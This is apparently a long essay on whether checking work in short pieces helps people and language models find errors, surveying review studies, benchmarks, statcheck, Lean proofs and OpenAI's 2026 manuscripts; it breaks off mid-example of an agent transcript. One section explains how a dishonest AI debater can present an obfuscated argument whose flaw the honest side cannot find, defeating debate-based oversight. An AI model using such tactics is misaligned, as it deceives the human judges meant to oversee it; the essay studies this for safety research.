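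The summaries were the same under both methods, so differences in the material can't explain the change. But averaging may explain much of it. Suppose a summary has 35 clauses, and annotators mark each one faithful with 80% probability without reading it. Their average scores would also have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, although they would agree on single clauses only by chance. So the closer scores don't show that people caught more unfaithful clauses. The annotators still had to search the whole source, however short the clause they were judging.

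Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, varied position instead of length. They gave 106 developers a code change with two unrelated defects in separate files, and swapped the positions of those files between two groups. Developers found one of the defects about equally often in either position. The odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half the developers had found it in the first position, about 26% would have found it in the last.

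Everyone reviewed the same code, so this is good evidence that reviewers can pay less attention towards the end of a long piece of work. It also shows that some defects are as easy to find at the end as at the beginning. The researchers also found that earlier files received more comments than later ones across 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects on GitHub, but nobody knows how many defects those files contained.

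The best-known figures on the size of code reviews come from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), its founder, Jason Cohen, reports on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when the change was larger or when they read faster, and Cohen advises reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time. SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject, but a more serious problem is that the large and small changes contained different code. A 2,000-line change may consist mostly of moved or automatically generated code, with few defects per line to find.

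Kemerer and Paulk (2009) had better data on review speed in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed several hundred programs whose developers had reviewed their own code and recorded the defects that turned up later. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in their code. However, the developers chose their own speed and may have slowed down for code they found suspicious.

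Of these studies, only *LongEval* and the swapped-file experiment held the material constant. Neither shows how recall changes with length, because *LongEval* measured agreement and the swapped-file experiment kept the length the same.

### Three scores for models that read whole papers

In 2025, three teams measured how well language models find errors in research papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT in May, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched an error on the list.

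In November, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 713 machine-learning papers. A model had planted an error in each paper that undermined one of its claims. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten passages per paper.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker for published AI papers, also built on GPT-5, that caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People examined 316 of its reports on other papers and confirmed 83.2% of them.

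The errors in these studies came from different sources and differed in difficulty, so the results do not show that detection rose from 21% to 60% in seven months. The papers' authors, and usually the journal's reviewers, had already missed the errors in SPOT. These include 27 cases of duplicated images, none of which o3 found in four attempts at each paper. Xi and colleagues removed easy errors by discarding any that the model that had inserted them could find again. After this and the earlier filters, only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had written were left. Bianchi and colleagues inserted mistakes by hand into copies of five of their own papers, including some that take little expertise to see, such as miscalculations and wrong citations.

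The two precision figures also measure different things. SPOT counts any report that doesn't match its list of errors as a false alarm, even if the report is correct. A checker that finds five real mistakes in a paper, only one of them listed, gets a precision of 20%. Son and colleagues think genuine unlisted errors are very unlikely, but Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four errors per paper in a sample of 60. They drew that sample from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so other papers may have fewer. Bianchi and colleagues also measured recall and precision on different papers, so we don't know how many false alarms their checker raised while finding 60% of the planted mistakes.

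Two results from these benchmarks are relevant to the question of length, although neither team designed them to test it. When Xi and colleagues counted only GPT-5's three highest-ranked passages instead of all ten, its recall fell from 39.1% to 19.2%. The model had read each paper in the same way, so recall can double merely because a checker may report more passages. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% at least once in four attempts, so rereading the same full-length papers also roughly doubled the share of errors found.

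For 48 errors that didn't depend on figures, Son and colleagues also tried giving models only the text, without the images. Recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 34.6% to 25.7% for o3. Some of the images were screenshots of equations and tables, so o3 may have lost useful evidence along with the distractions.

### Reading a paper in one pass or passage by passage

The most direct test appeared in June 2026. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. They then compared two ways of using the same model. In one, a single prompt asked it to review the entire paper and return every issue it found. In the other, a system called OpenAIReview took the model through the paper one passage at a time. (Despite the name, OpenAIReview comes from a lab at the University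 of Chicago, where several of the paper's authors work.)

OpenAIReview divides a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters. For each passage, it prompts the model to check for eight kinds of problem, including wrong formulas, inconsistent notation and overstated claims. It also gives the model the five passages before and the two after, and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The model updates this summary in a separate request after each passage.

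The planted errors ranged from a reversed sign in an equation to a conclusion that the results didn't support. One model wrote the errors, and another removed those that looked like typing mistakes or didn't contradict anything in the paper. One of the researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A model was credited with finding an error only if it quoted the altered text and explained what was wrong with it. The model that had written the errors also judged whether the explanation matched the error.

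The table shows recall on a subset of 24 papers, three from each field, for all six models.

| Model | One pass | Passage by passage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 24.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 14.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 18.3 |

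Every model found more errors when it checked the paper passage by passage than in one pass. The papers and errors were the same, so the difficulty of the material can't explain the gain. But the choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-5.5 found more errors in one pass than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did passage by passage. Switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 in one pass added 28.8 points, more than any model gained from checking by passage.

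### Which errors the passage method caught

Reading a paper passage by passage helped GPT-5.5 least with errors that are visible in a single equation. It should have helped most with those errors if models miss errors in long papers because they skim small details.

| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, one pass | GPT-5.5, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or interpretation | 67.0% | 85.2% |
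| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local mathematical edit | 45.8% | 47.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives a much larger gain for reasoning, from 36.8% to 68.4%. This was the smallest category, since only the proof-heavy fields had such errors.)

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the running summary helps the model notice conflicts between distant parts of a paper but does little for errors it can detect locally. GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation. If they are right, much of the gain comes from having the relevant context at hand rather than from having less to read.

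The four cheaper models don't fit the explanation as well. On the full set of 74 papers, their recall on local edits rose from about 46% with the one-pass method to 56% with the passage method, while their recall on false claims rose from 30% to 49%. The published counts by type probably understate these gains. They include every detected error but omit 1,890 undetected ones for the one-pass method and 970 for the passage method, so adding the missing errors would lower the one-pass rates more. A weaker model may overlook a reversed sign when it has a whole paper to review, while GPT-5.5 may miss the same edits for reasons that persist in smaller passages.

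The passage method also did worse in one field, mathematics, where GPT-5.5 found 79.3% of the errors (23 of 29) in one pass and 62.1% (18 of 29) passage by passage. The errors came from only three papers, so the difference could be due to chance. Dividing up a proof may also make its errors harder to find, since someone checking one part may need the exact wording of an earlier one. In computational complexity, another field full of proofs, the passage method found more errors than the single pass, 45.7% against 33.7%.

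### What else changed along with the size

The passage method shortens the text being checked much more than the text the model is given. Eight passages of 8,000 characters total 64,000 characters, or very roughly 10,000 English words. When a model checks the sixth passage of a paper that long, it is also given the other seven. But its instructions are to look for problems in that one passage, so it can't fill its list with objections to the introduction and stop. This resembles the forced verdicts on single steps, except that a model may return an empty list for a passage.

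The passage method also involves far more work. On a separate set of conference papers, running the two most expensive models cost $177 with the passage method and $27 in one pass. With the passage method, the models processed much of the text several times, and SPOT suggests that repeated reading alone can raise recall a lot. Spending the same amount on each method would have made the comparison fairer, for example by pooling the results of several complete readings. Nguyen and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning mode. With it on, the models might have done more work in a single pass.

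On the weaker papers in that separate set, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 22.15 comments with the passage method and 7.25 in one pass. The researchers also contrast 19 comments per paper with 3.7, but those averages come from two different models. Extra comments raise recall only if they identify planted errors, so random comments can't explain the gain. The model may still have included less certain objections that it would have left out of a shorter review.

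Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure precision on the planted errors, so it is unknown whether the additional comments were mostly right. They do have votes from users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. The researchers classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms and 49 as trivial. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest. Users also had no one-pass version for comparison.

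Adding more models helped about as much as changing GPT-5.5's method. Pooling the errors that all six models found passage by passage raised recall to 83.3%, 11.7 points above GPT-5.5 alone. The other models found these additional errors in the same passages, without any further division of the paper.

### Splitting a document can make the results worse

Nguyen and colleagues tested 'coarse, another open-source system that divides papers. One model instance writes an overview while others review the sections in parallel, and a final step removes duplicate comments and filters the rest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 'coarse found 20.7% of the planted errors, compared with 31.0% for the same model in a single pass. All four models tested both ways did worse with 'coarse than in a single pass.

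The researchers think coarse had low recall because it is designed to give authors a short list of priorities, typically five to ten comments. But it averaged about 18 comments with DeepSeek on the conference papers, so filtering may not be the whole reason. The sections could also have lacked context that OpenAIReview supplies through neighbouring passages. Testing coarse without its final filter would help to separate these explanations.

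In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler comparison on financial documents. They planted errors in Chinese research reports, contracts, tender notices and similar material. The errors ranged from impossible dates to growth figures that contradicted a table elsewhere. The researchers then gave three small models either a whole document or a series of separate chunks, and tested two of the models both with and without reasoning.

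When the prompt included examples of errors and asked the models to find all types at once, average recall was 28.5% for whole documents and 38.0% for chunks. Precision fell from 36.9% to 14.6%, so most of the models' reports on chunks were wrong.

These figures may contain a labelling mistake. He and colleagues write that asking for all error types at once consistently gave better overall scores than asking for one type at a time, but their results for chunks show the reverse. If they swapped the columns for the two methods, the correct figures for chunks are 29.4% recall and 32.2% precision. Chunks would then have made little difference to recall, though precision would still have fallen. Either way, the models did worse with chunks on F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.

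The researchers attribute this to contradictions between distant parts of a document, which a model can't detect when it is given only one of those parts. That can explain why recall didn't rise further, and missing context may also make a correct statement look wrong. The study supports the idea that a model is more likely to report errors in a shorter text, but it gives little reason to think that the model gets better at telling errors from sound text.

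The same benchmark includes one of the few human recall figures for long documents with planted errors. Two second-year finance students checked a sample of 100 documents. They found 61% of the errors that needed only general knowledge, 45% of those that needed financial knowledge, and 44% of those that needed reasoning across the document. About 84% of their error reports were correct. Documents in the full set average around 4,500 words by the researchers' count, about as long as a journal article, but the students' recall was well above the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%. The students had a different task and presumably knew which types of error to look for. Even so, their results show that people checking long documents can find more than a third of the errors.

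### Longer documents and the position of an error

In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) at Fujitsu compared documents of different lengths without dividing any of them. They took pairs of related design documents and planted two inconsistencies in one document of each pair, such as a process called "execute" in one and "execution" in the other. They used five pairs for each range of lengths and ran every language model ten times on each pair. The table gives the share of the inconsistencies that the models found.

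| Length in Japanese characters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| 500–1,500 | 82% | 93% | 92% |
| 1,500–2,500 | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 2,500–4,000 | 70% | 88% | 91% |
| 4,000–5,000 | 56% | 83% | 89% |
| 5,000–6,000 | 13% | 48% | 47% |
| 6,000–7,000 | 8% | 14% | 33% |

Detection fell sharply in longer texts, even though the number of planted errors and the question stayed the same. However, the drop came suddenly above 5,000 characters, which suggests a cause other than length. If GPT-4o had spread a fixed amount of attention over more text, as in the time formula, its detection rate would have fallen from 89% at 4,500 characters to about 78% at 6,500, but it fell to 33%.

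The models first had to convert each spreadsheet into a simpler text format, and Fukuda and colleagues found that long documents often lost information at this stage. A model can't notice an inconsistency if it has deleted one side of it. Models also missed errors when the relevant text survived, but the researchers don't say how many misses were due to each cause. They also used different documents for each range of lengths and measured only recall. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer from these results the length at which newer models fail. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors in whole research papers, most of which must be longer than these design documents.

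He and colleagues also report lower scores on longer documents. The best F1 from any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the set. But the two types differ in much more than length. Regulatory documents scored 50% despite being fairly long, and the researchers suspect that the models had seen similar regulations in training. Like the comparison between mathematics collections, this one can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences.

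The results from He et al. on position hold length more nearly constant, because every document, whatever its length, has a beginning, a middle and an end. The table gives scores for four of the nine models, and the paper doesn't specify which measure was used.

| Model | Error near the beginning | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
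| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |

Six of the nine models scored lowest on errors in the middle of a document, and seven scored highest on those near the end. The researchers compare this with how people remember the first and last items of a list best, but GPT-3.5-turbo shows the opposite pattern. The errors also differed between positions. Different kinds of statement tend to appear in different parts of a financial document, so the middle may contain harder errors. Fregnan and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same defects in different positions.

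Their developers did worse on one defect when it came last, whereas most of these models did best near the end. Reordering the files to help a tired person therefore may not help a model.

### How much of the gap could be due to size

None of these studies gives a figure that applies directly to human reviewers. We can still estimate a rough range from the two comparisons that kept the documents the same and counted planted errors, leaving out 'coarse' because of its filter.

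In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, checking passage by passage reduced each model's misses by between 20% and 36%. GPT-5.5, for example, went from missing 40.2% of the errors to 28.4%, a reduction of 29%. In the financial documents, splitting the text into chunks reduced misses by about 13% if the published columns are right, and by about 1% if He and colleagues swapped them.

The *BMJ* reviewers missed 71% of the major errors before any training. If checking smaller units had removed between 1% and 36% of those misses, the reviewers would have reported between 30% and 55% of the errors. At the top of this range, size would explain about 25 of the 71 percentage points they missed.

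The top of the range probably overstates the effect of size alone, because the method behind it also used more computing time, wrote more comments and supplied a running summary. It could understate the effect for people if they tire in ways that models don't. The results from the swapped files are consistent with a large effect on some errors, since developers had much lower odds of finding one defect when its file came last, but they found the other equally well in either position.

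## Cutting long work into short checks

Checking a long work in short pieces ensures that each piece is read and judged separately, but it hides any error that isn't contained in a single piece. A *cross-step error* is one that a checker can see only by comparing two or more distant parts or by noticing that something is missing.

### A trial report in which every paragraph is sound

In another version of the example, the paper on a new blood-pressure drug has a different fault. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered systolic blood pressure after twelve months as its main outcome. The paper they submit has forty paragraphs. In the methods section, they write that they compared systolic pressure after six months. In the results, they report a fall of 6 mmHg more than with a placebo (95% confidence interval 2 to 10, p = 0.003), and they conclude that the drug lowers blood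 pressure over six months. The paper omits the twelve-month difference, which was 1 mmHg and could easily be due to chance.

Suppose forty competent checkers each read one paragraph of a manuscript. The description of the analysis is accurate, the arithmetic is right, and the conclusion follows from the result. All forty correctly approve their paragraphs. Better recall on each paragraph would not help, because no single paragraph contains an error.

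Switching outcomes matters because it gives researchers several chances of a lucky result. If the drug does nothing and they measure five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. (Blood pressure at six and at twelve months would be correlated, so the real chance is lower.)

Checkers could also compare paragraphs with each other, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Forty paragraphs make 780 pairs, which take six and a half hours to check at half a minute each. Two hundred paragraphs make 19,900 pairs, which take about 166 hours. If checkers raise a false alarm on one pair in a hundred, even the shorter paper produces about eight false alarms. Comparing paragraphs also wouldn't expose the switched outcome, because the register entry isn't in the paper and checkers have to know to consult it. Chauvin and colleagues' novice reviewers, whose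 form required this comparison, caught far more switched outcomes than the journals' own reviewers did.

### Four kinds of cross-step error

| Kind of error | Example in the blood-pressure paper | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency: two parts can't both be true | 400 patients in the methods section, 360 in the results table, and no explanation | Both passages side by side |
| Omission: something necessary is missing | No twelve-month result | A list of what should be there, such as the register entry |
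| Shift of meaning: a term changes its sense | A "responder" is a patient whose pressure fell by 10 mmHg in the methods section, and one whose pressure fell at all in the discussion | The definition next to each later use |
| Unsupported conclusion: the evidence does not establish the claim | The researchers measured blood pressure but recommend the drug for preventing strokes | The conclusion together with all the evidence for it |

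The kinds overlap. The switched outcome is an inconsistency with the register and also an omission from the paper.

Cutting the work into short checks doesn't harm detection of all four kinds of error equally. Once someone has picked out the two patient numbers, comparing them is easier than reviewing the whole paper. A checker can also look for an omission by asking a short question, such as whether the paper gives a twelve-month result, but has to search the entire text before answering no. Unsupported conclusions are probably the hardest to check in pieces, since the evidence may be spread over many pages and the checker has to judge whether it is enough.

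Much also depends on what the checker can see while judging a piece, which can include more than the piece itself. PRM800K's labellers judged one line at a time with all the earlier lines on the screen, and the system that reviewed research papers passage by passage gave the model neighbouring passages and a running summary.

### The same translations, by sentence and by article

Translation researchers have directly tested what happens when people judge a text without seeing all of it. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced, based on ratings of single sentences, that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the system's translations of the same test articles and human ones. The translators saw either isolated sentences or whole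 articles, and judged either adequacy (how well the English conveyed the Chinese) or fluency (how well it read as English).

| | Preferred the human version | No preference | Preferred the machine's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 29% | 22% |

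On adequacy, raters put the machine slightly ahead when they judged single sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they judged whole articles, they put the human translators ahead by a significant margin. In one article, the system had given the name of a phone app in three different forms, which a rater who sees only one of those sentences may not notice.

Length alone could also sharpen a preference. If raters slightly prefer one translator in each sentence, that preference will show more clearly over twenty sentences, even if no error spans more than one sentence. This could account for the fluency results but not the adequacy results, because adding up a slight sentence-level preference for the machine would have increased its lead.

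The study measured preferences, not recall, and translation systems have improved a lot since 2018. But it kept the source of the translations fixed and varied how much text people judged at once, which almost no other experiment on human checkers has done. People judged the machine more favorably when they saw the shorter unit.

### Errors that depend on linked sentences

Language models also seem to have trouble with errors that involve several sentences, even when they are given the whole text. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 925 short clinical texts, about half of which contained one planted error. The models did well when the error was in one sentence, but often missed errors that required linking several, such as a treatment plan that didn't fit an earlier series of laboratory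 results. They sometimes chose the sentence next to the one with the error.

That observation comes from reading examples of the models' output, so it doesn't come with a rate. The closest measure is the recall for each type of error. Ahmed and colleagues think that errors in managing a patient's care depend most on reasoning across sentences. When given ten similar cases to consult, GPT-4.1 found the sentence containing the error for 54% of management errors and 78% of treatment errors. With the same help, GPT-5 found it for 85% and 95%.

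GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the texts with either kind of error, so it mostly had difficulty finding the erroneous sentence. But its overall accuracy at flagging was only 74%, so it must also have flagged nearly half of the sound texts. A checker that flags so many sound texts will also flag many texts with cross-step errors without having connected the steps.

Of two doctors who judged some of the same texts, one flagged management errors more often than treatment errors (83% against 72%), and the other flagged them slightly less often (69% against 73%). Management errors may be harder for models because detecting them requires clinical judgement, however many sentences are involved.

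### Summarising a book from the bottom up

If a checker can't read the whole work, one option is to condense it in stages and check each stage. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI did this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Their test books averaged over 100,000 words. A labeller judging a low-level summary needed only the passage it covered, and one judging a higher-level summary compared it with the summaries it was made from, so nobody had to read a whole book to supply a training label.

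For the final test, labellers did have to read the books. They rated summaries of 40 popular books published in 2020 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which was about the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

Omissions are the weak point of this method. A letter in chapter 2 may seem trivial until chapter 30. If the summary of chapter 2 leaves it out, a labeller higher up can't notice, because they see only the lower summaries. Suppose each level of summary keeps 90% of the details that turn out to matter. After three levels, 73% are left, though a checker comparing each summary only with the level below would find it 90% complete. Current models can take in a whole book at once, which removes that problem for the model but not for a person with twenty minutes to check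 the result.

Dividing a text does much less harm when the answer for each piece is nearby. In *When Do Agents Help*, Metzger (2026) had a language model match segments of classical texts to the corresponding parts of an English translation. On ten long discourses, the model recovered 71% of human editors' pairings in a single request, and 93% after Metzger cut the same texts into chunks. However, Metzger used the editors' pairings to decide where to cut, so that each segment stayed with its translation. Someone who divides an unchecked manuscript doesn't know which passages belong together.

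### Recomputing reported statistics

Some cross-checks are so regular that a program can do them all. Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 1.95, p = .04". The first two numbers determine the p-value, which here should be about .06. A free program called statcheck searches an article for results in this format, recalculates each p-value, and lists those that don't match the reported one.

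Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals for *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)*. About half of the articles with such results contained at least one inconsistent p-value. In about one article in eight, an inconsistency might have changed the conclusion, as it would in the example, where .04 counts as significant and .06 doesn't. Most of these articles had been peer reviewed, though reviewers would rarely have been asked to recalculate p-values.

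In a validation study by Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2017), statcheck had a recall of 85% to 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% to 4%, depending on the settings and assumptions. Those figures apply only to results the program can read, and it does not check p-values in tables or unusual formats.

This is the best case for short units because the check needs three numbers, the rule is exact, and the program applies it to the last result the same way as to the first. The program does not check whether the authors should have run that test, so it would give no warning about the blood-pressure paper with the switched outcome.

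### When nobody can find the wrong step

Some long arguments may be impossible to check piece by piece. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. When one makes a false claim, the other points to the faulty part of the supporting argument. The first has to defend that part by breaking it down further, and they continue until the dispute concerns a step short enough for a person to judge. The judge then settles a very long argument by examining only one small piece.

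This depends on the honest system being able to find the bad step. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument that must contain a flaw, though neither side can locate it. They had seen such arguments in practice debates between people.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It splits this into a thousand claims that the number has no factor in a particular range, with a different range for each. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it has to pick one, it will usually pick a true one and appear to lose.

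In this case the judge could just run the quick test. The worry is about questions where the judge has no such test. The judge also cannot reject every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more. But the answer has to come from a step-by-step procedure that the honest system can carry out, and an obfuscated argument may not provide one.

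*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, divides its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, an honest estimator can give each of the thousand parts a probability of 99.9% without knowing where the flaw is. A prover that doesn't know either will struggle to show that any estimate is wrong.

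The main assumption is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion's probability doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The thousand-part argument isn't stable. If its parts were independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% would lower the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. The prover therefore can't establish its claim with this argument, which is the desired result here because the claim is false. But an honest prover also couldn't establish a true claim with an argument that needs a thousand uncertain steps to hold. If that were the only known argument, the prover would have to find another, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence.

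The theorem is about systems that play well. It doesn't establish whether training would produce such systems, or how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. It also depends on the human judgements at the bottom of the debate being good enough.

### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a program can check every step, so nobody has to choose which ones to examine. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model writes both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The probability of missing an invalid step is close to zero and doesn't rise with the length of the proof.

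Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, since any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1). Lean would accept it because every step is valid, even though the definition doesn't match the meaning of "prime" in the original problem.

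The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers thin out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that he conceded he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and someone reading day and night at five seconds a line would need over two and a half years to finish it.

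The maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, said the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. So people checked one statement and the definitions behind it, and programs checked the rest. Experts haven't vetted the statements of most new theorems in advance.

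People can also be misled about which proof the program has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two don't match. One estimate in the written proof controls a solution's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. A second estimate differs in both its formula and its supporting argument.

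The same researchers give a small example of how this can happen. A user claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the user's proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so the theorem now has a valid proof even though the user's proof is still wrong.

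Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI suggests its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the researchers noticed the mismatch between the proof and the code only after two weeks of detailed checking. The researchers also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

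A dispute over another OpenAI result concerns what was proved. In October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. A committee of physicists handling the release published its own validation and assessment with the code. Woit is a fierce critic of the company's publicity, and his post is not a formal review, but his objection would stand even if every line of the code were correct.

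### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026); somebody has to read the arguments for the others.

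OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A wrong sign is a local error, and a careful reader of that step could have caught it. But a checker who had only one of the dependent manuscripts, and took the construction as given, might have found nothing wrong.

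Accounts of who found the error differ. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists corrections to proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

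People found and acted on problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) soon after the release. This isn't an error rate, because nobody had examined most of the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof. There seems to be no public count of how many of those results outsiders have since confirmed.

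These manuscripts may be slow to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that some of the texts were AI slop, which he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Dividing such a text into steps doesn't help much if the reader can't tell what each step is for.

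The number of problems the model attempted also matters. Suppose it solved 300 of the 4,000 and wrote flawed proofs for the other 3,700, and an internal check let through only 2% of the flawed proofs. That would add 74 bad results to the 300 good ones, so about one published result in five would be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why readers need to know about the failures to judge how far to trust an unformalised proof. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

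## Long reports, code changes and agent transcripts

Each step of a proof can be checked against fixed rules, but most of the work that companies now give to AI systems has no such rules. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and acting on the results. An agent may take a hundred actions to produce a report or change a program. Its *transcript* is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. People can label each action right or wrong, as they do with lines of algebra, but deciding what those labels should mean is harder.

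### A report on Sunday opening

Suppose a town library asks an agent whether it should keep opening on Sundays. The transcript has six steps:

- Step 1: The agent finds a file of daily visitor counts for 2025 and opens it.
- Step 2: It runs code that averages the counts. The result is 225 visitors on Sundays and 310 on other days.
- Step 3: It notes that Sundays are about a quarter quieter.
- Step 4: It searches for staff costs and opens a memo. The memo gives the cost of a Sunday, and mentions that the visitor counter on the Sunday entrance was out of order from April to June.
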